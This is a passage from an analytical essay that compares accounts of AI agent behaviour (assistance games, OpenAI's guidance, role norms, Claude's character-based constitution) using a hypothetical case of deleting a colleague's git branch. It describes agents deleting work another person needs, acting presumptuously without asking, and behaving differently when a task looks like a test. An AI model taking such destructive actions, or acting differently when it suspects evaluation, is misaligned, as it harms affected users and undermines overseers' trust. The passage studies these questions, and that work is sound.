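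Anthropic relies more on character. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026. Marks and colleagues describe the constitution as partly an attempt to create a new model of what an AI assistant can be, since fiction offers so many bad ones. They would like such a character to have traits that stories seldom depict, such as being comfortable with being switched off or modified. Claude would then accept correction because of its character, whether or not it was uncertain about its objective. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask for clarification when a task is ambiguous, so Claude is supposed to be unsure about users' wishes in the ordinary way a colleague would be.

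### Telling the accounts apart

Suppose the agent deletes the temporary files, lists the merged branches and asks Maya about Tom's. An assistance-game player would do this, and so would a conscientious character, a system aligned with the norms of engineering and a model that follows OpenAI's guidance. A habit learned in training could produce it too. The accounts make different predictions only when the case changes:

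| Account of the agent | Old messages make it almost certain that Maya wants Tom's branch gone | Maya orders the deletion, but Tom still needs the branch |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance game with Maya alone | Deletes it | Deletes it |
| OpenAI's guidance | Asks Maya | Warns her, then follows her decision |
| Norms of the role | Asks Maya and Tom | Holds off until Tom agrees |
| Character | Does what that character would do | Does what that character would do |

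The entries for OpenAI's guidance and the norms are interpretations, since neither OpenAI nor Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss this case. In the second column, the assistance-game player deletes the branch because Maya has considered Tom's needs and decided against him. If the player thought she had forgotten about him, it would have reason to ask her.

The first test works only if researchers know how sure the agent is. An agent that asks may be deferring to Maya on principle, or it may have read the same messages and be only 80% convinced. Researchers could ask the agent how confident it is in a separate conversation, or look for a belief inside the network, but both methods have the weaknesses described earlier. Researchers also need the agent to behave as it would in real work. OpenAI's revised guidance tells models to treat side effects as real even when the task looks like a simulation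 or a test, which would help if models reliably obeyed it.

The last row of the table shows how little the character view predicts until someone describes the character. The view predicts more about the effects of changes in training. If developers reward an agent for deleting unfinished branches without asking, they are rewarding what a careless or presumptuous person would do. By the reasoning of Marks and colleagues, the agent should then become more presumptuous in unrelated work, for example by sending emails without checking the recipients. If the training requests say that everything has a backup and that the agent should not ask, the same deletions are obedient, and the change should not spread. If the agent has only learned a habit about branches, its handling of emails should stay the same in both cases. An agent that calculates the value of asking a question should also be largely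 unaffected, unless training has altered its estimates of how harmful mistakes are or how disruptive questions are.

Researchers could also keep Maya's request and repository the same and change only the description of the agent, from a careful senior engineer to a blunt clean-up tool. On the character view, the agent should ask Maya fewer questions when it is described as a clean-up tool. In an assistance game, the description should affect the agent's behavior only if it provides information about what Maya wants. The large differences between harnesses in AM-Bench are the kind of result we would expect on the character view, but they could equally be learned responses to particular cues.

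Even a clear result might not hold for everything the agent does. In the tests, coding agents asked more questions when the target was vague, but did so less reliably when the action was vague and hardly at all when limits were missing. An agent could treat it as an open question which branches Maya means, yet assume that it may delete them. Each of Russell's two designs would then describe part of how the agent handles her request.
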